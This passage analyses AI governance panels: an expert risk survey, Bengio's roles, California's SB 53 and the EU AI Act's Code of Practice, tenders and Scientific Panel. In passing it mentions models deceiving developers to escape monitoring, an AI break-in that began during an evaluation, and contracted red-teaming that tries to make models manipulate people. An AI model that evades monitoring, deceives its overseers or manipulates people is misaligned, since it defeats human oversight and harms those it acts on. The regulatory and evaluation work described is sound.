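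Participants disagreed widely about priorities. All could pick three top concerns from the full list, and only 26.8 per cent picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity, perhaps because the severity scale measured that kind of harm poorly.

The most quoted result will probably be that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion would count as a catastrophe. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold. Two experts could agree on 10 per cent while one imagines a pandemic and the other a year of very costly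 fraud. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

The sample could also have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each person rated the dangers they specialised in. Four-fifths of the respondents came from Europe or North America. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate predictions did.

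The study gives some support to the choice of topics in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which has chapters on cyberattack, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It gives less support to some of the omissions. The experts ranked concentration of power near the top for severity and second among their concerns, yet the report dropped its chapter on market concentration after 2025. It also dropped its chapter on environmental harm, one of five risks whose estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent even with precautions. The UN panel covers both subjects, so its wider remit fits the experts' answers better on these points. The Umeå complaint that the report emphasised frontier risks is harder to judge against the survey, because the experts also ranked those risks highly.

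The study is also not a fully independent check on the panels. At least six of the 2026 report's writers, including Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray, also co-wrote the study, and many of the study's authors took part in it as experts. The ratings were anonymous, so nobody can tell how much this overlap affected the averages. Six people among 272 participants could not have moved the averages far on most questions, but they belong to a field whose members share many sources and assumptions.

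### One scientist, two chairs

Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the International AI Safety Report and selected its writers. On the UN panel, he is one of 40 members, did not choose the others, and serves as co-chair with a journalist whose main expertise is in disinformation and press freedom. He can influence the panel's agenda but cannot decide its text alone.

His experience probably helped the UN panel publish in four months, because he already knew the research and how to run a large group of writers. Governments also had good reason to want one of the world's most distinguished AI scientists. He could not have used his UN position to divide the subjects between the two reports, because the 2026 edition came out a month before the UN panel elected him.

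The main drawback is that agreement between the panels is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each had a one-in-five chance of exaggerating the same danger. Both would do so one time in 25 if they worked independently, but one time in five if they simply followed Bengio. The actual chance must lie between these figures, because most of the contributors are different and the UN members can outvote him. But both panels warn in similar terms about the dangers of waiting for evidence, and a government that cites them as two separate authorities is partly counting Bengio's judgement twice.

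Kahl lists several of Bengio's other posts, including seats on the EU's scientific panel and the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which funds research for Britain's AI Security Institute. The project awarded LawZero up to £697,756 for work that Bengio leads. A minister told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no part in choosing grants, but did not say whether members had declared interests or stepped back from discussions in the first funding round. Kahl argues that each institution checks its own appointment or grant and may assume that someone else has examined them together. He does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing.

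Each body could publish its chair's other relevant roles and explain how it handles them. Bengio's last documented term as chair of the International AI Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal. Even more simply, Britain could appoint a different chair for the next edition and let them choose new writers and revisit the scope. This would give governments a second opinion to compare with the UN panel's.

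## 2024 to 2025: California's expert working group and its frontier AI law

California is an unusually good test of a panel's influence because the earlier bill, the panel's report and the later law are all public. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. He asked a group of academics to advise on what should come next. Exactly a year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which cites the group's work in its opening section.

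### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, describes SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they would have had to hire outside auditors. A new state board would have updated the rules. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the computing cost of training it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

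The technology industry objected that the bill could drive AI companies out of the state, according to CNN (2024). *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the opponents.

Newsom (2024) gave different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He thought a model's cost and the computing power used to train it were poor guides to its danger. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, while the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

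But the governor agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He would not accept a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". So before the experts started work, he had decided that there should be rules and that empirical analysis should justify them.

### Experts from three institutions

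Newsom chose three leaders: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The task he gave them included a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

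Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047. According to Fortune (2024), she had written that the bill would harm American innovation, and her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The group's report lists Stanford as her only affiliation. Officials often pick advisers who share their views, and Li's appointment looks like an example. Her appointment may also have made the advice more useful, because companies would find it harder to dismiss new rules if an opponent of SB 1047 had endorsed them.

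*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, of whom 14 were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie. No contributor is listed with a company, trade union or campaign group. The outside reviewers, who included both Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, held a wider range of opinions than the contributors.

The group reviewed research and compared AI with earlier technologies, but did not test any models. It took most of its account of current risks from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. At least four of its members had also worked on that report, so the group's own report is not fully independent of it.

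The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. It received more than 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. The final report of 17 June summarises the comments without naming who made them, so an outsider can't easily tell whose objections led to which changes.

Between the draft and the final version, Bommasani and colleagues strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on computing power and put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident. They also added evidence, much of it from developers, that AI might help novices make weapons or might escape human control. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in May Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model as a precaution.

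The group did only part of what Newsom had asked for. It described recent progress and reported that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly or extremely fast, but it made no forecast of its own.

### Tobacco, oil and the Morris worm

Bommasani and colleagues used three main historical cases to argue for acting before harm is certain. The first was the early internet, which its designers built for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that he meant only to count connected machines, but it compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its weaknesses were very hard to remove.

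The second case is tobacco. Cigarette makers had research confirming that smoking was harmful but told the public that the science was uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild line of warning on each packet and displaced stronger measures that some states wanted. The third case is energy. Energy companies accurately modelled global warming from the 1960s through the 1980s but publicly called such projections speculative. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy draws the same lesson from both industries, that governments should make companies disclose what they know and have somebody independent check it.

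The working group added three shorter examples of regulation that worked: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968.

These comparisons are persuasive partly because readers know how each case ended. The people who warned early about cigarettes and carbon dioxide were right, but a legislator in 2025 could not know whether those warning about AI would be. A fairer selection would have included a technology that turned out to be safer than experts feared, or one that early rules damaged. Some commenters proposed other cases, and some objected that AI companies already publish far more about their risks than tobacco companies did. The working group replied that it was not accusing AI companies of having the tobacco companies' motives. The pesticide example is also less clear-cut than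 it looks, as the dispute over Alar shows.

### Disclosure, outside checks and thresholds

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. It wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and how people use their models. As evidence of secrecy, it cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which leading developers averaged 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models after release. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser, had helped create the index.

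The working group also addressed outside assessment. It distinguished contractors whom a developer pays from third parties with no commercial tie to the developer. Companies' terms of service often forbid the testing that independent researchers do, so the group recommended a legal safe harbour for researchers working in good faith.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy might not be breaking any law, so the group suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report such breaches and extending protections to contractors. It also proposed an incident-reporting system like those for aircraft and vaccines. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. Some of the authors had already recommended such a system as members of the US National AI Advisory Committee.

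The most technical chapter is about thresholds, which decide whom a law covers. A threshold can depend on the developer's size, the cost of the model, its test results or its effect on the public. Bommasani and colleagues proposed three practical checks on any choice:

- determination time: how early does a developer know that the law will apply?
- measurability: how hard is the quantity to measure, and do people agree on the method?
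- external verifiability: can anyone except the developer check the figure?

A developer can estimate the computing power a model will need before training starts, but nobody knows the number of users until after release, which is too late for a rule about how to handle training data. However, computing power is a poor guide to how people will use a model, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed. The working group therefore wanted it to serve, at most, as a first filter. It also advised against generic tests of company size, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown.

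### What the law kept

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, and in several places weaker than the report.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's report | SB 53 (enacted) | Left out of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Computing as a first filter only; no generic size tests | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million | Thresholds based on test results or public impact |
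| Safety plans | Compulsory before training; ban on unsafe release | Disclosure of risks, safeguards and security | Large developers publish a plan and must follow it | Ban on unsafe release |
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Third-party assessment; safe harbour for researchers | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part | Audits; safe harbour |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Consider contractors and dangers that break no law | Protection for safety staff, including for dangers that break no law | Contractors |
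| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; the public may also report | Most incidents that injure nobody |
| Maximum penalty | 10 to 30 per cent of computing cost | No figure | $1 million per violation | Larger fines |
| Public computing cluster (CalCompute) | Yes | Outside its scope | Yes, if the state funds it | – |

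SB 53 mainly requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state sets no minimum standard for the plan, but it can fine a company for breaking its own promises, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise less. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

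### Tracing the report's influence

Frontier AI was on California's agenda before the working group existed. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and when the governor vetoed the bill, he promised to keep working on the subject. The group could therefore have influenced only which remedies the state chose.

The order of events suggests that the working group's report influenced SB 53. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, and no senator voted against it. A later legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), attributes the duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports to amendments in the Assembly, the other chamber. By 12 July business groups were complaining about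 the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, so at least some of the new duties entered the bill in the weeks around the final report of 17 June. The new duties also lost the bill some support. The Senate accepted the amended version in September by 29 votes to eight, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

The clearest sign that the act borrowed from the working group is their shared wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, opens with legislative findings that repeat several of the group's principles almost word for word. The group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The act repeats this sentence without third-party evaluations, an edit that matches the removal of audits from the bill and was evidently made to fit what the legislature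 was willing to pass.

Such findings impose no duties, so copying them may show only that Wiener wanted to borrow the group's authority. A later provision is better evidence of the group's influence. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered. It must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law applies to them, how complex the test is, and its "external verifiability". These are the group's three checks in the same order, and the group also used the unusual term "external verifiability".

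The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 sought to implement the report's recommendations, though it said later in the same analysis that the bill incorporated only some of them. Anthropic cited the group in a letter supporting the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which opposed the bill and wanted changes, quoted the group's warning about company-size thresholds. Both sides quoted the report selectively, but the opponents' use of it is good evidence of its standing.

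The first of three rival explanations, that legislators were simply responding to the veto message, accounts for why Wiener wanted expert backing better than it accounts for what the law contains. Newsom had said what he wanted, and Wiener needed his signature. But SB 53 leaves the governor's main stated objections unanswered. It still uses computing power to determine coverage, adds revenue as a criterion, and ignores whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk setting. Newsom signed it anyway and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

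Company lobbying accounts for much of the gap between the report and the law. The committee listed the cuts that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which took the law further from the group's advice. They also removed the requirement to publish risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally, and large developers now send the state confidential summaries instead.

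The sponsors' plans explain most of what SB 53 shares with SB 1047. On the day of the veto, the groups behind SB 1047 promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to continue working on AI safety legislation. Two of those groups, Encode and Economic Security California Action, later sponsored SB 53. CalCompute, the idea of protecting whistleblowers, and the threshold of 10^26 operations all came from the earlier bill.

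In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required published safety plans and incident reporting and set fines of up to $30 million. It did so without advice from a governor's panel, so California would probably also have passed some frontier AI law without its working group. The group's report more plausibly helped make disclosure the main remedy, supplied the criteria for revising the thresholds, and gave a governor who had vetoed one bill a respectable reason to sign another.

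### Evidence as a condition and as a product

The group's phrase "evidence-based" policy was already in dispute. All three of its leaders co-wrote "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", a 2025 article in *Science* with 20 authors, of whom Bommasani was the first, according to the references in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The California report argues at length that governments should use the best available evidence and, where it is limited, adopt policies that generate more. Disclosure, access for researchers and incident reports all generate evidence without requiring anyone to prove a catastrophe first.

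Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues defined evidence broadly enough to cover unproven risks. In medicine, evidence-based policy often means randomised trials, but the group included simulations, adversarial tests, historical comparison and theory. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. The example makes their argument look stronger than it is, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. But they were right that waiting for observed harm would rule out any preventive law.

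In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agreed that evidence is irreplaceable but warned that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They argued that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to play down the urgency, delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985. They wanted regulators to aim first to make risks easier to identify, study and deliberate about, and proposed 15 goals for doing so.

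Both sides want rules that produce information, so they are closer than the titles suggest. Casper and colleagues worry most that officials will use missing evidence as an excuse for inaction, while the California group was also concerned about burdensome rules based on weak evidence. It is also hard to define when a standard of evidence is "too high", and campaigners can say this of any standard that blocks a bill they favour. A sensible compromise is to require stronger evidence for more burdensome rules. Modest evidence is enough to make a large developer publish a safety plan, since the requirement is a small burden and easy to reverse, but a ban on releasing a model needs a stronger case.

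### How the standard of proof selects risks

The California group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with older tools. If 10 in 100 untrained people could plan a dangerous experiment with a search engine and 13 in 100 could do it with a new model, the marginal risk is 3 in 100. Researchers would need about 1,800 volunteers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. A panel that insisted on such a trial would almost never report the risk, even if it was real, while one that accepted expert judgement or a developer's own tests might report it prominently.

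The standard of evidence also affects which kinds of harm a panel reports. Following the International AI Safety Report, Bommasani and colleagues put scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias, unreliable answers and loss of privacy among the risks with clear evidence of harm. For large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attack and loss of control, the evidence was growing but unclear. A panel that required observed harm would have reported only the first group. SB 53 instead covers weapons, serious crimes that AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control, which mostly belong to the second group.

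The Assembly committee justified this choice on grounds of marginal risk, because each of these dangers had previously required an expert. A test of marginal risk counts what is new, so it gives less weight to familiar harms such as bias and fraud, even where they do more damage. The remit also mattered, because the working group read Newsom's request as being about frontier models and left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. Newsom had also just signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known harms from AI. The legislature did not get its choice of catastrophes from the working group, since SB 1047 had already covered much the same ones, but the group's broad view of what counts as evidence made that choice easier to defend.

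The law defines an incident more narrowly. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an evaluation and injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it. The working group wanted incident reports to reveal dangers that nobody had foreseen, but under SB 53 the state may not hear of many of them until someone has been hurt.

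## 2024 to 2026: experts and contractors in the EU's AI rules

The EU's AI Act gives some expert advice nearly the force of law. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice.

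Signing the Code is voluntary, but a signatory can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines gave companies no such advantage, so the Code's wording matters more to them.

### Thirteen chairs and three drafts

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024 and divided them among four working groups. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, led the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on identifying and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies'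 internal governance. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

About 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others signed up. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. After each draft, they collected written comments, met participants and rewrote the text themselves. Participants had no vote. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the chairs finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, then judged the Code adequate.

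Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Campaigners complained that this gave large technology companies better access than others, which the Commission denied. The chairs had a practical reason for the workshops, since developers know best which tests are feasible. The obvious safeguard is to publish the developers' requests and which ones the chairs accepted.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

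In their first draft the chairs listed six types of systemic risk. By the third draft, signatories had to assess only four.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
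| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of control | A possible source of other risks |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Optional | The company considers it and decides whether it is systemic |
| Privacy, the environment, democratic processes | Not on the main list | Optional | The company considers them and decides whether they are systemic |

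Under the final text, a signatory's duties differ greatly between the two kinds of risk. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, gather outside evidence, test the model, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity, and keep monitoring after release. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For discrimination, it must consider whether its model poses a systemic risk of this kind. If it concludes that the model doesn't, it doesn't have to produce scenarios, tests or an estimate. This is still somewhat stricter than the March draft, in which considering such risks was only a suggestion.

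The chairs based their case for the shorter list mainly on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. An old, small model can discriminate against job applicants as readily as a new one, so on this reading discrimination belongs under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and under existing equality law. Under the Act, the code should also take account of international approaches, and governments and developers elsewhere had concentrated on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

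Civil-society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. These members complained to the Commission that the drafters were narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and the preamble gives bias, discrimination and disinformation as examples.

The definition mentions both a model's capabilities and its reach, so each side can cite it. The chairs' test is sensible, but they applied it unevenly, because people can also run manipulation campaigns with older models. Reach is the better argument for keeping discrimination on the list. If thousands of products use the same model, one bias in it can affect millions of people.

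Companies thought the drafts went too far. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation in the EU. The group argues that such lobbying weakened the rules. The timing is consistent with that, since the next draft, in March, made assessing the risk of discrimination optional. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government also lobbied against the Code, in a letter from its mission to the EU. The letter became public in late April, about six weeks after that draft, so it is unlikely to explain the change on discrimination.

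Lobbying doesn't explain the whole list very well. Under its December 2023 safety framework, OpenAI was already tracking almost the same four dangers: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomous models. The similarity suggests that the chairs took their categories from developers and the researchers around them. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, and three months later the chairs still made assessing manipulation compulsory. They could easily have dropped that risk if they had simply been giving companies what they wanted.

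OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, whereas the members of Parliament had complained that it fell short.

### The consultancies that helped with the Code

The AI Office also hired outside help with the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the contract went to two consultancies, Wavestone from France and Intellera from Italy (part of the Accenture group), and to the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, says it also helped with the preparation.

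The chairs decided what went into the Code, which limited the consultants' influence. But 1,000 participants produce far more comments than 13 people can easily read. Anyone who sorts or summarises those comments can affect which objections the chairs notice, even without writing any of the text.

On 4 June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that two of the firms had a direct commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone had said in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to bring Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, into French companies, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Accenture earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender specifications ruled out firms with "conflicting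 interests which may negatively affect the contract performance".

In 2020 the Ombudsman criticised the Commission for hiring BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how banking rules should account for environmental and social risks, even though BlackRock invested in the banks concerned. The Ombudsman wanted stricter checks on bidders for policy-related contracts. Citing this precedent, the campaigners asked the Commission in their complaint about the Code to apply such checks.

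The Commission does not seem to have answered the charge in detail. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two groups said they had raised the conflict at the end of April and received no response by June. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a finding on the consultancies either.

The commercial ties are well documented, but the complaint makes a much stronger case about the firms' motives than about anything they did. Their motives were also mixed, because a firm that installs Copilot for its clients gains from light rules on Microsoft but can also make money advising clients on complicated rules. Critics of "consultocracy" would say this is why a government should not have to guess which interest will prevail. The Commission could have settled most of the argument by publishing its assessment of each bidder's interests and a list of the tasks each firm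 carried out.

The Ombudsman has taken up other complaints about AI. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the Code lets developers leave out missing data on energy use, although the Act requires disclosure (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

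A later case does concern a conflict of interest. On 10 September 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, as its AI envoy. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had objected to this appointment too, along with Transparency International EU, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

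### A €9 million tender for tests

The AI Office needs its own tests to check whether companies have assessed their risks properly. In spring 2025 it invited bids for technical help worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A July listing, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives an estimate of €9.33 million. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) breaks down the lower figure by lot.

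| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as bias, discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

Four of the lots match the four compulsory risks in the Code. The Commission opened the tender about two months before the chairs finished, when the March draft was the latest version, so officials were buying tests for a list that the chairs had not yet settled. They may have expected the list to stay the same, or drawn the same categories from the Act's preamble. If the chairs had put discrimination back on the compulsory list in July, the Code would not have matched the Commission's contracts.

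The fifth lot is the exception, because it funds work on risks that the Code leaves to companies' judgement. If its contractors produce a convincing test for large-scale discrimination, the AI Office could use the results to challenge a company that had decided the risk was not systemic. But the lot is small, since CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control account for €5.6 million (70 per cent) of the €8 million for the five risk lots.

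The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets similar tasks for all five. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to agree on a risk model, scenarios for how the harm might occur, and thresholds. They then build new tests, which only the Commission will have, and fit existing public tests into the same scheme. They also write a standard procedure and reporting template, run more complex studies on request, and brief officials regularly on new models and incidents.

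The early workshops may matter more than the tests. Suppose the participants assume that 100 people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and that a new model would raise each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The expected number of successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.03 a year. If the threshold is 0.1, the model passes. If they assumed 1,000 attempts instead, the expected number would be 0.3, and the model would fail with the same test results. Nobody knows the number of attempts, so the contractors and officials have to choose one. The Red Book's committee would have called this choice "risk assessment policy" and asked them to write down their reasons.

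Keeping the new tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking the tests. The Commission could still publish the risk models and thresholds without revealing the questions, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

### Who won the contracts

SamuelK, who works for a firm that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained on an AI safety forum in July 2025 that the usual consultancies won these contracts because they knew the paperwork, though he thought most of them didn't understand the issues. He urged AI safety organisations to apply and offered free help. His work gives him an interest in finding new bidders, but the first lot turned out largely as he had hoped.

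The contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI staff, 2026) lists the partners as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risk. The subcontractors are GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and two specialist firms, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The work will last three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the fourth lot, where it will try to make models manipulate people.

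Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics at Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis describes the contract as building on its earlier support for the Code. Such experience is useful, but relying on it means that one firm can help prepare a rule and then help decide how to measure compliance with it.

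Choosing FAR.AI avoids the conflict that campaigners saw in Wavestone, since a safety non-profit does not earn its income from installing chatbots. But people who join such organisations usually already believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that belief might affect their guess about the number of would-be attackers. The pool of specialists is also small. SecureBio (2026) calls this its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the EU and the US later agree that a model is dangerous, the same organisation may have written tests for both.

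### The Scientific Panel

The Act also created a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission's call for applicants set the panel's size at 60 and required at least four-fifths of members to come from the EU or associated European states (European Commission, 2025). According to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. That was ten months after companies' duties began and two months before the Commission could enforce them.

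Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than three members. When two candidates were equally qualified, the Commission preferred the one from the under-represented gender. Most members are academics, and the others come from public bodies, research organisations and civil society. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish specialist in catastrophic risk, as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian expert in AI policy, as vice-chair.

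Under the Act, members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models and may not take instructions from anyone. They must declare their interests publicly, and the AI Office must manage potential conflicts. The European Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies. The EU's panel is more open about these interests than the UN panel, which had faced criticism for keeping its members' declarations private.

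These rules are aimed at AI companies and do less about the overlap between the panel, the Code and the contractors. Samwald, Bengio, Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard, four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, are now members of the panel. So is Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI. Anderljung has worked for years at GovAI, one of FAR.AI's subcontractors. The panel advises on how to evaluate models, and the office it advises pays FAR.AI to devise such evaluations. This is a problem even if neither man is biased, because few people enjoy telling colleagues that their tests are poor. Members with a stake in a contract could leave the room when the panel discusses it, and the Commission could publish a record of who did.

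### The qualified alert, step by step

Most of what the panel produces is advice that officials can ignore. The qualified alert is its one formal power, and the Act sets out how it works:

- **Suspicion.** The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from the developer if it needs more.
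- **Alert.** The panel sends the AI Office a reasoned document that names a contact at the developer, describes the facts and explains the concern.
- **Notice to the member states.** The Commission informs the AI Board before it uses its powers to look into the matter.
- **Investigation.** The Commission may demand documents and information, evaluate the model itself, or appoint experts to do so, including members of the panel. It may also formally designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings in the stricter duties.
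- **Measures.** If the investigation justifies it, the Commission may require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce the risk. It may also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has to tell the Board what it does.

The Act requires the Commission to keep the Board informed but uses "may" for investigations, which makes them optional. An official who disagreed with the panel could therefore choose not to take further action against the developer. That would be politically risky, though, because 60 experts would have put a warning in writing and the member states might well ask about it after an accident.

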